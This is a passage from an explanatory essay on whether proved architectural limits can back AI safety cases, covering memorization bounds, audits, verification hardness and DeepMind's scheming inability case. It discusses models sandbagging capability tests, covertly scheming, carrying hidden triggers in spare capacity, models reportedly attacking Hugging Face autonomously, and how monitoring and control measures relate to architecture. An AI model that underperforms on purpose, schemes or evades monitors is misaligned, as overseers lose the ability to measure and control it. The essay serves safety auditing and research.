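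The word "cannot" can also mislead, because most circuit theorems rule out only perfect accuracy, while someone reading an audit will take the word to mean that the system never succeeds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes a checklist item on whether an argument uses its key terms consistently.

### What a limit would add to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several types of argument that a developer could use. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if they published its weights and removed every restriction.

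In the standard version, a red team (people who act as attackers) lists ways the system could cause harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that a system should pass if it could carry out the harmful plans. Developers fine-tune the model to do these tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. This conclusion also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it.

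Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not understand the first premise well. Fine-tuning can fail because there are too few examples, because the examples show the wrong strategy, or because the optimisation gets stuck. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that tests for dangerous capabilities assume the model is doing its best.

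A proved architectural limit would make both premises unnecessary, because it applies equally to a model that hides its ability and to any fine-tuned version. The auditor can also do the analysis without the weights, even before training starts, when the design is easiest to change. No behavioural test offers all of this. However, someone who steals the weights could also add layers or attach tools, and the limit would still hold only if those changes stayed within its margin.

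*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a type of argument that seems to need an architectural limit. One example claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". The paper suggests supporting this claim with training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. But refusals depend on the weights, so further training can remove them.

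### Harmful behaviour can be easy to compute

Most behaviours that worry auditors have no formal definition. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and narrows it to specific scenarios, including one in which the model helps a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. It then uses hacking exercises as a proxy for the attack. The paper lists mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a safety case could use. But how much a model helps someone depends on what that person already knows, so the amount of help is not a function of the model's input alone.

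Some harmful behaviours have a simple definition and may be very easy to compute. Suppose the concern is a single answer to a single prompt, such as 1,000 tokens of instructions for making a poison. To write it, a model must produce the right next token for the prompt alone, then for the prompt plus the first token of the answer, and so on. This is a list of 1,000 inputs with their correct outputs, and theorists have worked out how large a network must be to store such a list.

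Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network only 12 units wide can store any N labelled points with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if no two points are too close together. Their network works in three stages:

- The first layers map each point to a position on a number line, with all positions at least 2 apart.
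- The next layers find which group of neighbouring points the input belongs to. A million points would form about 4,500 groups of about 220. For each group, the weights hold two very long whole numbers, one listing the positions in binary and the other listing the labels in the same order.
- The last layers use Telgarsky's sawtooth to read these numbers a few digits at a time. When a stored position matches the input, the network outputs the corresponding label.

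The long numbers require weights of about √N bits. If each weight has only B bits, a similar construction needs about N/B parameters, and no network can use far fewer. The weights therefore need about as many bits in total as the list they store. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the poison instructions contain about 17,000 bits, so they fit in about 1,060 16-bit weights. A model with a trillion such weights has room for nearly a billion answers of that length.

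The theorem covers plain feedforward networks, but *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) proves a similar result for transformers with averaging hard attention. Any such transformer that answers yes or no can be enlarged by adding one attention head to the last layer and six coordinates to each token's vector. With suitable weights, the larger transformer gives a chosen answer whenever certain input bits match a chosen pattern, and the original answer on all other inputs. A limit on size therefore can't rule out one harmful answer to one prompt, unless the network is too small to implement even that behaviour.

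A model's size does rule out memorizing most long lists of random data. By the counting argument, a model with a million 8-bit weights can reproduce at most a tiny fraction of all possible ten-megabyte files of random encryption keys, though it could still store any single key.

### An audit that succeeds

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network. The form records the applicant's religion for official statistics, and the bank claims this entry cannot affect the decision.

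The auditor first establishes what the system includes. Here, it includes the script that fills in missing entries, the network that calculates a score, and the script that turns the score into a decision. It also includes any database the scripts consult, since the database might hold the same entry.

In a small version of the network, the inputs are income, debts, postcode and religion. One hidden unit takes income and debts, a second takes debts and postcode, and a third takes income and religion. The score uses the first two units, and a separate statistical output uses the third. The auditor can write each layer's wiring as a table of 0s and 1s, then multiply the tables to get the number of paths from each input to each output.

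| Output | Income | Debts | Postcode | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistics | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No path connects the religion entry to the score, so changing that entry leaves the score unchanged whatever the weights are. In a large network, a program can check for such a path by following connections backwards from the score, which takes time proportional to the number of connections.

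To confirm that the bank uses this network, the auditor rebuilds the software from its source code and checks that the result matches the files on the bank's servers. The connection has to be absent from the program, because if the bank only sets its weight to zero, retraining could make the weight nonzero. Even without retraining, an entry corrupted to infinity could change the score, because zero times infinity gives "not a number" in floating-point arithmetic.

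The scripts need the same check. If the first script rejects any application with a blank entry for religion, the entry affects the decision without going through the network. The auditor can also change the entry in some sample applications and rerun the whole system, and a single changed decision would refute the claim.

The remaining steps are easy. The behaviour is already a function, so the auditor doesn't need to translate it into another one. The bound is exact at every size and precision, so adding a million units to the scoring branch would not weaken it, and only a new connection would.

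The claim is still narrow. If 80 percent of applicants from a postcode share a religion, the network can predict the religion of an applicant from that postcode with 80 percent accuracy. The audit shows that the bank does not use the recorded entry, but the bank may still treat religious groups unequally.

### An audit that fails

Suppose another auditor wants to show that Llama 3.1 70B cannot find exploitable flaws in software, but a company runs the model as an agent that writes out its reasoning, saves notes and runs code. The agent can run existing flaw-finding programs, so a limit on the model's forward pass does not apply to the whole system.

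To get any further, the auditor has to narrow the claim to a single forward pass, in which the model reads a program and immediately answers whether it has a flaw. The narrower claim loses most of its value because the company doesn't use the model that way. The auditor can easily confirm the architecture, since Meta has published it.

The auditor then needs to define a flaw, and could count a program as flawed if some input makes it write outside its memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. A program can run any calculation and write outside its memory only if the calculation finishes, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a flaw either. This limit applies to all architectures, but it also applies to human experts, who still often find flaws.

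The auditor can restrict the claim to short programs without loops. Such a program can simulate the shuffled cups by starting with a ball under the first cup, applying one shuffle per line, and writing outside its memory if the ball ends up under the first cup. A model that is right about every such program can therefore track the cups.

But no useful bound is available for cup tracking, so the auditor has no margin to report. The known limit rests on an unproved conjecture, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction suggests that Llama's 80 layers are enough to track the cups through any list of shuffles that fits in its context window. Replacing the cups with parity gives a bound that rules nothing out.

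Even a much stronger theorem about cups would not make the audit valid, because a model that fails on these artificial programs could still find real flaws. One easy flaw to spot is a call to the C function `gets`, which copies a line of input into memory without checking its length. The C standards committee removed the function in 2011. A single threshold gate with 48 input bits can recognise the six characters " gets(", so a network that applies this gate at each position in a program can find some of these flaws.

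An architectural claim is also easy to refute, because one model with the ability disproves it for every model with the same architecture. Kahn reports that several of OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. So no valid proof could show that those models' architecture rules out hacking.

### Certifying behaviour from examples

If the architecture doesn't rule out the behaviour, the auditor has to examine the particular model. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis asked how many examples it takes to prove that a model computes exactly the intended function, when the auditor knows only its architecture and its outputs. The examples are sufficient if no other function the architecture can compute matches all of them.

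In one of their cases, a threshold circuit reads three numbers and accepts if the third is the sum of the other two. Two gates are enough for this. A third gate can make the circuit accept every proposed sum when the first number has one particular value, while leaving it correct everywhere else. With 64-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ such altered circuits, one for each value of the first number, and each example can expose only one of them. If the architecture has room for a third gate, the auditor needs at least 2⁶⁴ examples, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, to rule them all out.

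For every function that a threshold circuit with at least two layers can compute, one spare gate is provably enough to make the number of examples needed exponential in the input length. For transformers, one spare attention head and six spare coordinates have the same effect. Without the spare capacity, some of these functions need only polynomially many examples.

The result is relevant to inability claims because the intended function could be "never gives the harmful output". Each altered circuit would then have a hidden trigger that produces that output.

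An auditor who accepts a polynomial number of wrong answers still needs exponentially many examples. A polynomial number of examples is enough if the auditor accepts wrong answers on a fixed fraction of inputs, but for the 64-bit circuit, 1 percent of inputs would allow about 10⁵⁶ wrong answers.

Trained networks can have similar hidden errors without anyone planting them. For each of three number lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits), Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 transformers to recognise correct sums. Each model first had to pass checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers without a mistake. On a larger test set, 1 of the 8-bit models, 10 of the 10-bit models and 44 of the 12-bit models still made errors. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models failed on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten, but an auditor picking at random would need about 96 percent of the 3.1 million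 examples in the test set to have a 95 percent chance of doing so.

Estimating the error rate of one model takes much less work. If a model passes 299 random tests, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 percent of inputs drawn the same way. But an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random, and those tests could easily miss a rare trigger.

### Checking the weights

An auditor who has the weights can ask whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that answering this question is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output.

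The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The condition "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" becomes the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which, when the inputs are 0s and 1s, is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. To penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1, the network also includes ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is positive unless x is 0 or 1. The output is the sum of all these terms, so it is 0 exactly when the inputs solve the 3-SAT problem. Anyone who can always tell whether such a network can output 0 can therefore solve 3-SAT.

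The ReLUs cause the difficulty. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that without activation functions, the question becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which always settle the question but may take exponential time, from incomplete ones, which use faster approximations and sometimes can't give an answer.

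The worst case is harder still for transformers. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that deciding whether two transformers with unique hard attention compute the same function is as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory. It also reports that no algorithm can verify softmax transformers in general if their precision is finite but has no fixed limit. A deployed model has fixed precision and a limited context, so an auditor could in principle try every input, but there are far too many to try in practice.

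Auditors could instead look for the part of a network that produces a behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of this task are also NP-hard or harder. For example, finding a small group of units that reproduces the network's output on a single input remains hard even in networks with fewer layers. Some less ambitious versions have efficient algorithms. If the group may contain unnecessary units, an auditor can efficiently find one that reproduces the behaviour and identify a unit in it whose removal stops it from doing so.

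### How published safety cases have changed

Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied largely on inability arguments. Clymer and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working as models improved, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The case relied on tests of stealth and of situational awareness, the model's knowledge of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) found moderate support for the claim that the model does badly on those tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. DeepMind had not ruled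 out sandbagging or made clear whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools and long-term memory.

They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, although nobody had hidden anything. The same objection would apply to a mathematical proof that a model lacks stealth, because the proof would replace the tests but not the argument that severe harm requires stealth.

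*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) revises DeepMind's case to rely mainly on control measures, such as monitoring, that would stop a capable model from causing harm. It lists as unresolved whether tools, memory and accumulated context give a model stealth abilities that the tests missed, and says there is good reason to drop the inability argument altogether.

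Architecture can still support a control argument. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, all else equal, choose architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequential reasoning, at least until other methods give as much insight. A low opaque serial depth would then be a reason to expect that monitors can read a model's longer plans, but it would not be evidence that the model cannot make them.

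### What developers disclose

All of these uses of architecture require facts about it, and different limits require different facts.

| Limit | What the auditor has to know |
|---|---|
| No path from an input to the output | every connection, including those through scripts, caches and databases |
| Fixed memory | the size and precision of the state, and whether any layer can attend to the whole text |
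| Embedding dimension | the length of the vectors and the number stored per document |
| Number of units | the units, activation functions, number format and order of additions |
| Opaque serial depth | the layers, loops and any vectors passed from one run to the next |

Anyone can look these up for an open model such as Llama or Gemma, but companies disclose much less about closed models. Raschka could not tell from public sources whether The Information had correctly described the looping in OpenAI's Astra. Pachocki said OpenAI would share more details of the architecture later.

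Outsiders can sometimes detect a false statement about a model's width. If a service reveals the scores for every token in the vocabulary, the table of those scores across many prompts has a rank no greater than the model's width, apart from rounding. A rank above the stated width would prove that the developer had understated it. A rank at or below the stated width would not confirm it, because the model could be wider and not use all of its dimensions.

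Redwood Research proposes that companies regularly publish externally verified reports about their architectures. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models the company uses only internally. The verifiers wouldn't have to see the architecture. Redwood suggests that it could be enough to interview employees and give them a way to report false statements to the verifiers.

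That could work for a large change, such as a switch to long chains of hidden vectors, because many employees would know about it. But an auditor needs the code to check a claim like the bank's, because a single overlooked connection can invalidate it.

A published depth figure also may not cover the system an auditor has to assess. Sheffield and colleagues leave out any computer that a model controls through tools, because they want to measure the model's own hidden reasoning. An auditor claiming that a system cannot do something has to include that computer.
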